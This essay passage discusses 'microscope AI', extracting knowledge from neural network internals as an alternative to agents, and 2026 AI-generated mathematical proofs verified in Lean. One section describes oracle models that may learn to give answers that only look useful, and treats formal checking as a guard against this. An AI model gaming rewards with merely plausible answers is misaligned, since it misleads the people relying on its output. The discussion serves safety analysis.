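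Olah expects networks to become easier to interpret as they improve towards roughly human-level performance, because weaker networks lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and have muddled ones instead. Beyond that level, the concepts would stay clear but become increasingly alien. Cammarata's retrained image networks are evidence against the first part of this theory, because nearly all the neurons in their last layer were easy to interpret at every network size.

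The second part is the more serious problem for microscope AI, which is most valuable when the model has learned something people don't know. Olah hopes people could understand these alien concepts with effort and would find them extremely useful. Hubinger suggests AI assistants could help people keep up, but then somebody would have to check the assistants too.

A sceptic in a later debate accepted that a readable model of the world would give people a great deal of new knowledge, but doubted that this would be enough to compete. The sceptic guessed, with "huge uncertainty", that a readable GPT-10 would be about as useful as an ordinary GPT-6. The guess isn't based on data, but it illustrates how extraction could produce many discoveries and still be a poor substitute for agents.

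### From safety strategy to scientific method

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines microscope AI as applying interpretability to knowledge discovery. It compares microscope AI with statistics and other established ways of finding patterns in data, rather than with AI agents. The established methods typically assume linear relationships and can't handle huge datasets that mix different kinds of data, but neural networks can.

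Besides the work on AlphaZero, the examples include a network trained on defendants' mugshots and judges' decisions, which researchers used to study how facial features affect judgments. In another project, researchers analysed an image network to find previously unknown features of an immune cell's shape that predict which proteins it makes. In a third, researchers used a language model to turn psychology articles into a graph of causes and effects, then used the graph to generate hypotheses. The third example fits the definition only loosely, because the graph came from the model's written output and not from its internals.

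Sharkey and colleagues say most scientists can't yet use microscope AI because it requires expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject being studied, and few people have all three. They expect automation to make it more accessible.

This version doesn't require anyone to give up agents, so its successes are evidence that interpretability can help scientists, but not that extraction could replace the systems Olah was worried about.

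### Why agents are cheaper to use

Even with a perfect microscope, people would have to act on the extracted knowledge themselves. An agent can answer a customer or adjust a robot's grip almost at once, while a person who consulted extracted knowledge for every such decision would be slow and expensive. Hubinger thinks microscopes could compete with agents when there are only a few important decisions to make, as in running a company or directing research. A person's salary then adds little to the cost, and customers or business partners may prefer to deal with a human. People could also use the knowledge to build safer systems for tasks that require many quick decisions.

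Olah agrees that microscopes are unlikely to be competitive overall, and puts most of his hope in the other three uses of interpretability. According to Hubinger's account, a group of developers with excellent tools and a strong lead might rely on microscopes for some time, perhaps long enough to learn how to make agents safe. The proposal would then require restraint from those developers as well as better tools, because they would be giving up income that their competitors could still earn from agents.

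### What else people could do with the knowledge

Understanding how networks work can help developers build more powerful ones. Olah accepts this but thinks the benefit to safety outweighs it. If designing networks through understanding works better than trial and error, AI will advance faster, but developers will also know much more about what they are building. If it doesn't, interpretability won't speed up AI much but will still be useful for audits.

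Olah's experience suggests that trial and error is hard to beat. Olah's team found that the neurons for three-dimensional curvature in an image network all formed in one place, which suggested that adding neurons there might improve the network. Meanwhile, someone else added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

Readers of Hubinger's post objected that partial understanding could be worse than none, because it might be enough to build a more powerful system but not enough to make it safe. Developers could also use each new insight to narrow their trial and error, and end up with a better model that they don't understand either. Olah's argument doesn't rule out either outcome.

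Knowledge about the world can be dangerous in a different way, because people can misuse it. A model that predicts how mutations change a virus could help someone design a vaccine or make the virus spread more easily. Keeping the model from acting doesn't prevent this misuse, and nobody can withdraw a published mechanism the way a developer can withdraw a model.

Another proposal is to train an AI only on science, engineering and mathematics. Hubinger raises a related concern that this could give people powerful technology without improving their ability to make AI safe. Sharkey and colleagues mention that interpretability might also help developers remove knowledge about biological weapons from a model. Researchers must find knowledge in the network before they can remove or extract it, so the same tools could reduce the risk or add to it.

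Leap Labs, a company that uses interpretability for scientific discovery, has responded to a critic who argued that basic insights into networks advance AI capabilities as well as safety, so their effects aren't reliably good. The company said it works with narrow models, each trained on a single domain, not state-of-the-art general systems. The critic agreed that these narrow models were not a concern, but thought the methods developed on them might be.

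This reply largely addresses the risk that the model has aims of its own, but it does less to address misuse, since a narrow model of viruses could be just what an attacker needs. The critic's remaining worry is weaker than it may seem, because methods have so far mostly moved from language models to biology rather than from biology to language models. But a company that sticks to narrow models is no longer offering an alternative to general-purpose agents.

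### Asking for a proof instead

In 2026, mathematicians obtained major results from AI by asking for proofs, without reading the models' internals. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reports that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most from a single prompt. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis after months of guided work with the company's AI, Claude.

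The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. One way to state it is that a standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* is never wrong by more than

C·√x·log x

for some constant C and every x from 2 upwards. Mathematicians had to prove the theorem about knots themselves, but Claude produced most of the argument for the Riemann hypothesis in its output.

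Claude was an oracle here. Developers have to reward oracles for useful answers, so oracles may learn to give answers that only look useful, a weakness that microscopes are supposed to avoid. In mathematics, a computer can remove this risk by checking the proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and Alpöge's proof took 17 million lines of Lean code.

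A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent programs compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib.
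4. The proof is valid. Several separately written checkers accepted it, and two of these come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

The checkers ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them. People could be sure the theorem was true without trusting Claude or knowing anything about its aims. Microscope AI would need a reliable check of the whole model to offer comparable assurance for claims that people can't test independently.

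### A verified result that people don't yet understand

The certificate covers whether the proof is correct, and the Lean and Mathlib communities look to future work to explain its new ideas. According to Torres, Alpöge released only Lean code because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. On the same day, another mathematician posted a 940-page proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. People could read this proof, but within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it.

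Shortening Alpöge's proof has not been enough to explain it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude, rewrote it in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of its original length. Rubinstein also wrote a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a certain sum over powers of primes and two estimates, which it proves from published theorems. But it reduces the upper bound to 13 further hypotheses and proves none of them outright, so this November draft shows why the bound would be enough without yet explaining why it holds.

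The Riemann hypothesis itself now does very well on the six steps of knowledge extraction. It is true, it had never been proved before, and mathematicians can state it and use it, but they don't understand why it is true. The opacity is in the proof, which anyone can inspect step by step, rather than inside a network. Carter treats understanding what AI systems produce as a separate problem from interpretability. Reading Claude's activations might reveal which ideas mattered most to its search, but the proof is complete without the activations.

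Not all AI-generated proofs are this opaque. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three results from the same day by how "digested" they were. The most digested, about an idealised fluid without friction, has a proof that people can read. The second, about fluids with friction, has a clear general strategy: build an approximate solution numerically, then prove that an exact solution exists near it. Its write-up still needed work. The Riemann proof came last, although Tao noted that mathematicians could at least ask its human author for help.

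A readable account from an AI system may also fail to match the proof that the computer checked. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's earlier result about fluids did not match the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but someone who studied only the written version would learn a different argument.

How much this matters depends on why people wanted the answer. Days before OpenAI announced that result, Tao (2026) pointed out that solving the problem would not radically change weather prediction, because engineers and scientists already simulate fluids well. The problem was valuable largely for the new mathematics people might develop while solving it. Tao worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask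 whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. The comparison is somewhat encouraging because, as Carter notes, studying engines' moves has made top grandmasters stronger than any previous generation.

Carter proposes building AI systems to explain discoveries to human researchers. For language models, this is a more direct route to understanding than microscope AI, because the discovery is already in a form that people and other programs can examine. Outside mathematics, however, no program can check a discovery the way Lean checks a proof. A suggestion about what a protein does needs a laboratory test whether it comes from a language model or from a feature in ESM-2. Asking a language model is usually easier, but researchers who want to know what ESM-2 has learned about proteins still have to look inside it.
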